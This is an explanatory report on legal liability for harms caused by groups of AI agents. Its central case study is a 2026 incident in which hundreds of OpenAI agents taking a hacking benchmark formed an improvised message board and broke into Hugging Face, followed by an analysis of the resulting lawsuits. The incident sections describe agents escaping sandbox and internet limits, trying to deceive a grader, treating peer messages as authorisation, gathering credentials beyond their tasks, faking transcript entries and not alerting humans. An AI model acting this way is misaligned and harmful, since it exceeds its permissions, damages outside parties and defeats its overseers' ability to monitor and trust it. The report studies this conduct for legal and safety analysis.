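# Legal responsibility for harms caused by emergent groups of AI agents

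## What the law needs in order to hold someone responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Many companies now run several agents at once, and agents from different companies have begun to deal with one another. An emergent group is a set of agents whose joint behaviour arises from their interaction, without anyone designing or ordering it. Such a group can do damage that nobody intended, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The existing rules on legal responsibility were made for people and companies, and how well they work for groups of agents is an open question.

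Even a single agent usually involves several parties. The provider develops the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to use, and the principal is the person or company it acts for (often the deployer). The supply chain can be longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes chains in which one firm prepares the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it to a particular job and a fourth builds the surrounding software, possibly all in different countries.

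In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a purchasing agent from firm A. The purchasing agent hires a logistics agent from firm B, and the logistics agent calls a pricing agent from firm C. Each agent works as specified, but together they cause a loss of $900,000.

### How agents come to form a group

Agents can form a group without communicating directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which multiple agents operate and can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The link might be a structured request from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both agents read and write. This definition is broad, and for legal purposes it helps to separate groups by where their plan comes from.

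Some groups have an orchestrating agent, which splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) likens this agent to a local manager, because the human may deal only with the orchestrator while the agents below it run unattended. Coding tools already work like this. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations generally had many agents but did not deliberately connect them, and that coding tools were one of the few exceptions. The orchestrator is an obvious place to start tracing legal responsibility, since somebody chose it and gave it its task. But Gabison and Xian warn that if liability attached only at the level of the orchestrator, nobody would have a reason to improve the agents beneath it.

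In other groups, the agents divide up roles as they go, without a person assigning them. Gabison and Xian think liability is the same whether roles are fixed or adaptive. That seems right where one company owns every agent and could have stopped any of them, but it is less convincing where the agents have several owners and none of them chose who would do what. Gabison and Xian also limited their analysis to systems of up to a few dozen agents because they doubted that groups of a hundred or more would become practical any time soon, an assumption the Hugging Face attack has made outdated.

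In the loosest kind of group, agents share no task and may never exchange a message. They only react to what the others have done, as pricing programs do when they track a competitor's prices. An episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, shows how far a reaction can spread, although these agents did have a common task and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues recount that four agents spent four days searching, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

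Control also depends on who owns the agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a group can log all of them and shut any of them down. When agents from several organisations interact, each organisation controls only its own, and on the open internet there may be no common rules. The hospital's case is mixed, because its purchasing agent hands out work much as an orchestrator would, but firm B's agent brought in firm C's.

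### What a claimant or prosecutor must show

Legal systems differ in detail, but they generally require the same few elements to hold someone responsible. Someone must have done something wrongful or failed to do something they had a duty to do, and some rules also require a particular state of mind. That conduct must have caused the harm, and the harm must have been a foreseeable result. The law must also attribute the conduct to a person whom a court can punish or order to pay.

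Most crimes and some civil claims require a mental state, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. In criminal law this is called mens rea. The Law Commission gives an example from financial services, where it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make false statements to induce someone into certain agreements. Suppose a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false claims win more contracts. No human reads the messages before they go out. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew of a false statement, or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. A company's knowledge generally has to come from a human inside it, and no human knew, so there might be no crime even though investors were deceived.

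To prove causation, the claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A defendant can also argue that some unconnected later event broke the chain of causation. With AI systems, defendants seem to have room to argue both that the harm was unforeseeable and that the chain was broken, because often nobody can explain why a system did what it did. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that has passed every safety test and then, for reasons nobody can establish, injures an infant while cleaning. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, only that a machine moving around a home might hurt a child somehow, which weakens the makers' argument that they could not have foreseen the injury. They have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution, because the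 claim then fails for lack of wrongful conduct. The Commission also sees the opposite problem, that if everybody expects AI to behave unexpectedly, it becomes hard to name a harm that is not foreseeable.

The "but for" test works especially poorly when there are several contributors, because each can say that the loss would have happened without them. English law partly addresses this through a rule called material contribution to damage. It applies where several parties, each in breach of a duty, contributed to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The claimant then needs to show only that a party's conduct materially contributed. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this approach for AI. The taskforce is a group of legal experts,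 and courts are likely to consider its statement on AI harms but are not bound by it. Because the rule covers only parties in breach of a duty, it does not apply to a firm whose agent contributed to a loss without any lapse on the firm's part.

An AI agent has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, sue and be sued. Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself, so every claim has to be brought against a human or a company. The Law Commission and the taskforce agree that this is the law in England and Wales, and Gabison and Xian, writing about the United States, note that attempts to treat an AI system as a distinct entity have failed. Some scholars would change the rule. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that conferring personhood on an agent may be prudent when many others depend on it and responsibility for its conduct is too diffuse.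 The Law Commission calls legal personality for AI a potentially radical option and suspects that the systems of 2025 did not yet warrant it.

Finding the right person to hold responsible often depends on who owed a duty to whom. In the famous negligence case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the court looked past the retailer and made the producer answer for the harm. The Law Commission points out that nobody has settled which duties each firm in an AI supply chain owes to the person at the end of it.

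### Civil and criminal liability, and the main routes to each

In a civil case the victim sues, usually for compensation, and has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes to punish and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. One event can lead to both. Since most offences also require mens rea, a loss that nobody intended or knew about is much easier to bring before a civil court than a criminal one.

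Negligence is the default basis for a civil claim. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant harm. Breach means failing to take reasonable care, a standard well short of perfection. A developer's duties are typically to make reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. Herbosch adds that negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage, and that American product liability law consistently does. If the 900,000 dollars in the hospital's case is purely economic loss, these restrictions could be an obstacle before any question about AI arises.

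Under strict liability, the defendant pays without proof of carelessness. The most common form of strict liability is for defective products. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Courts judging a design often ask whether a better alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. An agent that works exactly as specified can still have a design defect, because the specification itself may be defective. It is less certain that an agent is a product. Courts have sometimes classed software as a service, and a provider that runs its agent on its own servers for a fee may not have sold anything. Herbosch nonetheless expects courts to treat agents as products.

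Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employer's for an employee's wrong. Authorities disagree about whether it can apply to AI agents. Gabison and Xian assume that an American principal who exercises enough control over an AI agent can be vicariously liable for what it does. The UK taskforce rejects this for England because, as Mishcon de Reya explain, one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An English employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misused an AI tool. The English reasoning is hard to fault as doctrine, but it has the odd result that a company may avoid vicarious liability by replacing a careless clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistakes.

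Two other doctrines narrow that difference. Some duties in English law are non-delegable, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Someone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the duty is meant to prevent, even if they were not negligent in using the AI. The hospital's duty covers harm to patients but not money lost in purchasing. In the United States, a principal can also be directly liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian would apply liability for careless selection to the human's original choice of an AI agent, and liability for failure to supervise once that agent starts selecting further agents itself.

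When more than one party is responsible for a harm, joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of them. Whoever pays may then try to recover shares from the others. The rule matters most when the harm is indivisible, meaning that nobody can split the loss into parts with different causes. Courts could instead divide the loss according to each party's contribution, but Gabison and Xian expect them to avoid this when the contributions of several agents are impossible to separate. Joint and several liability protects victims well, but it applies only once at least one party is liable under some other rule.

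### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which the usual tests identify no person or organisation that can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) coined the term in *The responsibility gap*, which concerns machines that learn. Matthias argues that people are responsible for an act only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does while it performs to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

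Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules after delivery. One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its own parameters and that nobody could have predicted the result. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

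Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is in court. A legislature can impose strict liability, which would make the elevator's manufacturer pay even if it did nothing wrong. The gap remains for crimes that require knowledge and for negligence claims against people who took every reasonable precaution.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four. The first, which Matthias had described, is a gap in culpability, where nobody is blameworthy. The second is in moral accountability, where people cannot explain to each other why something happened. The third is in public accountability, where officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. The fourth is in active responsibility, where the people who build or use a system do not see preventing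 harm as their job. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that Danaher identified a further gap in criminal law, concerning retribution. Lawsuits depend mostly on culpability, but a victim who cannot get an explanation will struggle to prove their case.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also dispute that machine learning is the root cause of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no single person is to blame for it.

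Some doubt that there is much of a gap to fill. The Law Commission observes that plenty of harm already occurs without anyone being liable, and that a gap needs closing only if it defeats the purposes of liability. Herbosch goes further and argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted refinements, since courts in medical malpractice cases already deal with uncertain causes. This is persuasive for a single agent. But Herbosch's analysis mostly concerns one developer and one deployer, and it expressly treats everyone further up the supply chain as part of the developer, which removes much of what makes groups of agents difficult.

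When several agents are involved, the responsibility gap widens, partly because it is harder to prove what caused the harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete from cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Better logs would help with both, at least within one organisation. If the agents belong to several firms, each firm may hold only part of the record. Better logs would not help with what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where there is no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. Such a harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together, and nobody can sue a set of agents because it is not a legal person.

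Corporate law offers a partial precedent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that the law already holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees, and cites this as a sign that the problem is tractable. But a firm is a group agent, a collective organised to have its own representation of the world, its own goals and the capacity to act on them. A set of agents that merely react to each other's prices has none of these features, and it has no bank account from which to pay damages.

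Harm is also harder to foresee when agents interact, because a firm can't test its own agent against every agent it will ever meet. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, and concludes that a resulting harm may not be traceable to any one principal's choices. The paper identifies the platform's operator as a possible defendant, because allowing unmoderated interaction is itself a choice about safety. The hospital's case has no such operator. In Matthias's scheme for ordinary machines, whoever runs a machine that performs to specification is responsible for the result. Each of the three agents in the hospital's case performed to specification, but none of their specifications covered what they would do together.

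## How separate OpenAI agents became a group and attacked Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate test problems broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone or to work together. This is a relatively simple case of harm by an emergent group, because OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer of every agent, and most of the agents' messages to each other survive.

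Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation and is accompanied by a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an outside investigation by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents write out as they work. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted rest on that reasoning.

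### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known vulnerability and has to use it to retrieve some data, called the "flag". Many of the tasks are impossible, which the test's creators did not intend. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

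Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Of those that later took part in the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards used in customer versions so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around these restrictions.

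Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. These agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and METR concluded that the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they already had.

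The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the grader worked. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got data out of a Hugging Face server, and others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part. In total, roughly 700 agents participated.

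The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

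The attack then slowed, and nobody has explained why. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and by then all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, a day after an alert about suspicious activity inside its systems, and said so publicly on July 21.

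There had been earlier signs that agents were communicating with each other. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and later that month an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were also using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agent activity then caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI has since found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

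### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work. About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board and a much larger compute budget. The older agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer became an orchestrating agent, though no person had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and agents that took them on often passed parts to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took over coordination for the attack on Hugging Face and assigned their peers to particular "lanes".

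They also developed rules for using things they shared. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to HOLD while it worked, or VETO a plan. In one case, a file that a whole team depended on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file after no one vetoed the plan. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and resumed control. Later, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for this purpose.

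Agents sometimes treated messages from other agents as orders. OpenAI describes one that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its task did not cover harm to outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this an authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more authority than the first. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and one researcher suggested to METR that this training could explain why they complied.

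Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent promised to take part, writing in its reasoning "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it then ran the experiment.

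Goals spread in a similar way. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which the agents called a "swarm" or a "collective". Many knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One acknowledged this but continued, on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

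METR judged that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The clearest example is their investigation of the grader, which a lone agent could not have carried out. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the answer is graded. Agents on the board arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after their own runs had ended. A dozen or more agents helped with one such attempt, which revealed the beginning of the command that starts the grader.

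Whether the agents were an emergent group in the full sense depends a little on what counts as design. No person designed the board or assigned the roles. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, OpenAI's agents had also used improvised channels to cooperate, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI therefore helped to produce agents that were inclined to form a group like this one, although it did not plan it.

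### Conflicts, refusals and gaps in the record

The cooperation often broke down. One agent's automatic updates to Hugging Face blocked other agents' work, and it ignored their requests to pause. Another agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. The veto system was sometimes a formality, as when an agent announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when there were none. The group never found a general way past the grader, which was its main aim. METR could not tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

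Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left. Others joined the attack but resisted particular tactics. When one agent proposed using a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. OpenAI also reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Because of this disagreement, the 1,200 agents can't be treated as a single mind, though they could still be a group agent, since companies contain dissenters too.

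METR's evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had faked, which makes the transcripts harder to use in court.

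OpenAI also had a good deal of influence over the outside investigation. It set the dates, which ended on July 13, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report points out. METR also admits that its wish for other AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting choices. The broad account is still fairly reliable, because METR and OpenAI agree on it and because the messages show agents giving orders, following them and arguing about them. The more detailed claims about motive and organisation deserve more caution.

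### Whether the agents formed a group agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the theory of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They hold that some collectives, such as firms and states, are agents in their own right, and that statements about what a company wants can be literally true. Franklin and Rachman interviewed List about AI swarms three months after the attack (*Q&A*, 2026). List's three conditions for agency are that an agent represents the world, has goals, and can act on them. Firms meet these conditions. A crowd moving through a public space can show patterns that no individual planned, but it is not organised in a way that meets them.

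The best evidence that the OpenAI agents shared a representation of the world is their mistaken belief in a grader that read transcripts. The first coordinator received this belief from its predecessor as an established fact, and it guided the work of hundreds of agents for days. However, the agents may each have held the belief separately, since nearly all of them ran on one model and any of them could have read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion. The agents also used the board to revise their explanations. When they noticed their computers restarting unexpectedly, they first blamed memory errors, but that explanation fell out of favour after others reported restarts that did not fit it. This looks more like a representation that belonged to the group, because no single agent had seen all of those cases.

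It is harder to establish whether the group had a goal of its own. Its apparent goal was to find a way past the grader that would work for everyone. Some agents gave up their own chances for this, which suggests the goal was partly independent of what each member wanted. However, many of those agents thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the grader would fail them for it. One described its own prospects as near zero and its sacrifice as rational. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the grader deleted its own experiment minutes before submitting, having decided that the benefit to the others was too small to justify the risk to its task.

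METR analysed the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour and 21 to helping their peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but if they are roughly right, most agents expected the attack to serve their own tasks, and a minority were acting for the group as such. The same is probably true of most companies, where employees who work for the salary still contribute to the firm's goals, provided that the firm has some way of setting them. On the board, the coordinators set some of the goals, but no agent had to accept an assignment.

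The capacity to act is the easiest condition to satisfy. The group changed things in the world, including at Hugging Face, and it acted through its members much as a company acts through its staff. It is less clear how long this capacity lasted. Activity on the board fell sharply once the coordinators stopped, whereas a company survives when its directors leave. But METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to get back into OpenAI's systems.

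A loosely organised group agent seems to have existed for a few days, though its ability to act was clearer than its goals. It might have consisted of all 1,200 agents on the board, only the 700 attackers, or several smaller teams. The three agents in the hospital's case are much further from meeting List's conditions, because each pursues its own instructions and none keeps track of the whole transaction.

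In *AI*, an August 2026 essay on the attack, Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents, calls what happened collective cognition. The term refers to what the members of a system can know and do together, and it does not require the members or the system as a whole to be conscious.

### A causal test of collective agency

List's conditions leave a lot to judgement, since people can disagree about what a group represents or wants. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based on behaviour. They ascribe collective agency to a group when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as those of one rational, goal-directed agent.

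Their simplest example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action. The critic predicts how much reward the action will bring, then compares it with the actual reward. The actor aims for a high prediction, and the critic aims for an accurate one. Neither part aims for the reward itself, yet the pair appears to pursue it.

The test begins with a "causal game", a model of who makes each decision, what each decision affects and what each participant is trying to achieve. In a game with an actor and a critic, for example, the actor tries to choose the action for which the critic predicts the highest reward, and the critic tries to predict the actual reward as accurately as possible. The model also describes how each participant would change strategy if the other did, or if the environment changed.

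A simpler model replaces the actor and the critic with a single agent that chooses a to maximize r. This model therefore doesn't represent the critic separately.

The next step is to check whether the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one, a relation known as causal abstraction. The simple model has to match both what the group does now and what it would do if things were different. Suppose action A gives a reward of 2 and action B gives 5, and the critic has had enough experience of both to predict these rewards correctly. The actor picks B. If the reward for A then rises to 7, the critic learns to predict 7 and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same two choices, so the simple model matches the detailed one in this case.

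It could also fail. If the critic wrongly predicted a reward of 1 for A, and the actor therefore never tried A, the critic could not correct its mistake. The pair would stay with B even after A became the better choice. The simple model would wrongly predict a switch, and it would be wrong to describe this pair as one agent pursuing the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also require an agent to be non-trivial, meaning that its strategy must differ between at least two situations. Without this requirement, anything could pass for a rational agent if one assumed that it was indifferent between all outcomes, because every choice would then be as good as any other. They also show that the result can depend on the definition of rationality. A group may fail under the usual definition, on which an agent always picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff in the circumstances, but pass under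 another. In a study of voting procedures, they measure how far each procedure turns the voters into a collective agent, so the result can be a matter of degree. Courts would find that awkward, since they normally need to decide whether or not something is a legal actor.

The simple model would treat the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a single agent that wants to get past the grader. This explains well why hundreds of agents changed course when a way into Hugging Face opened up, and why the first coordinator apparently lost interest when the search there found no connection to the test. But a rival model, in which 1,200 agents each want to pass their own task and help each other when it takes little effort, explains much of the same behaviour.

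Choosing between the two models would require changing the agents' situation and observing their response, for example by telling them on July 9 that the grader did not read transcripts. If each agent wanted only to pass its own task, it would submit its flag and stop using the board. If the group had acquired a goal of its own, such as gaining more access, some agents would carry on. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because OpenAI has shut down and encrypted the research model, and METR could not run it even during the investigation. The causal test specifies what would count as evidence more clearly than List's conditions do, but much of that evidence is unavailable in this case.

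### What the corporate comparison leaves out

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, could arrive as a group of less capable agents. Most safety research assumes that it will arrive as one very capable model. In the paper's scenario, the agents form a group agent in the way that people form a corporation. The group might have beliefs and goals different from those of its members and do things that none of them could do alone.

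The paper gives the example of a financial report. One agent splits up the job, a second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first puts the results together. None of the four can produce the report alone. The paper proposes similar signs for recognising general intelligence in a group. The agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve, across a wide range of subjects, and stable networks form among them. The OpenAI agents showed something like this, but only for a few days and on a narrow range of problems. As copies of one model, they also had an advantage that the paper predicts, because such copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims than a group of different agents or people.

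The paper distinguishes group agents from a looser arrangement in which agents trade with one another, like people in a financial market, and useful results emerge from prices. Both can be very capable, but only group agents resemble a corporation. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because either kind of system could do harm that tests of individual agents would miss. The corporate comparison helps show that a group can be more capable than its members and can behave in ways they would not, but it is much less useful for deciding who should pay for the harm.

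A corporation can pay for harm because it is not only an agent but also a legal person with property. The OpenAI agents had neither legal personality nor property. Their computers and accounts belonged to OpenAI or to outsiders whose credentials they had used. List raises this difficulty in the interview with Franklin and Rachman. When no employee or director is to blame for a harm, the law can still hold the corporation liable and take its assets as a sanction. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI group.

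Punishing the swarm raises the same problem, because a court that found it guilty would have no separate offender to sentence. OpenAI stopped the agents, removed the accounts they had created and locked away the research model. These steps may prevent a repetition, but they do not compensate Hugging Face, and OpenAI bears any cost. Legislators could give groups of agents a legal identity and require them to hold funds. Punishment and compensation would then depend on the legal identity and the funds, whether or not the group met List's three conditions.

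OpenAI also would not escape liability if the swarm was not a group agent. List compares harms that nobody answers for to an avalanche, but a person who carelessly sets off an avalanche can be liable, as can a company that carelessly runs a dangerous test. The evidence of group behaviour still matters to such a claim because it affects what OpenAI should have foreseen after the signs in May and June, and which precautions would have worked. Checking each agent separately might not have been enough if the danger came from what the agents passed to one another.

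List suggested in 2021 that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability for what they do, or both. The second option requires knowing who will take the liability, but it does not require settling what kind of thing a swarm is. In the Hugging Face attack, the obvious candidate is OpenAI, which owned the agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes them as "one population with one owner".

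## The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI owned every agent in the attack, so plaintiffs had an obvious company to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued on September 29, 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, both in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face has not sued. Neither case appears to have had a ruling by early December, and OpenAI's only known responses are statements to the press.

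Both suits rest mainly on choices that people at OpenAI made before the attack, so a court may never have to decide whether the agents formed a group with its own intentions. This approach works better for the state's claims than for LASST's main claim, which requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly.

### The LASST suit

Section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime statute, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer, or cause it to be accessed, without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code such as a virus.

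Section 502 itself lets victims sue only if they own or lease the computers or data involved. LASST doesn't own or lease them, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful under that law if it violates another law, including a criminal one. LASST can therefore rely on section 502 without being the victim, but it still has to prove every element of the violation.

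Most of those elements look easy to prove, since OpenAI's own report describes how the agents got in and what they took, but knowledge is harder. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, to show knowledge, LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

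The allegation about the agents is the part of the suit most relevant to group intent. To support it, LASST cites written reasoning in which some of the agents called the attack unethical and outside their task. But a company's knowledge normally has to come from its human employees, so a court would need a new rule to treat an agent's knowledge as OpenAI's. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the simpler idea that the agents were tools OpenAI used, because a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the company.

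The allegation about employees avoids that difficulty but requires evidence of what particular people knew. LASST says that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking, and that it gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. According to LASST's timeline, which Bot Mutiny sets out, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, to reach the internet by May 26, and they took administrator control of Artifactory on June 26. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7.

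These facts are good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of knowledge, because someone can know that agents can reach the internet without knowing that they are breaking into another company. Proof of wilful blindness might substitute for proof of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that lawyers often cite for the test, the US Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness was not enough. The on-call staff's advice in June to let a run continue looks more like bad judgement than a deliberate effort not to know. The restart on July 7 is more useful to LASST, provided the people who approved it understood what the agents had done to Artifactory.

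LASST's second theory, which does not depend on section 502, is that OpenAI's business practices are unfair because other people suffer the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Under this theory, LASST does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. Lotz notes that the complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The theory's weakness is that "unfair" is a vague standard. One test that California courts use weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, and OpenAI could reply that it has to test its models' hacking abilities to release them safely.

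LASST must also show that it has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation spends responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss. But the time must serve a mission the organisation already had and be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI may well question that separation, since suing is a large part of what LASST does.

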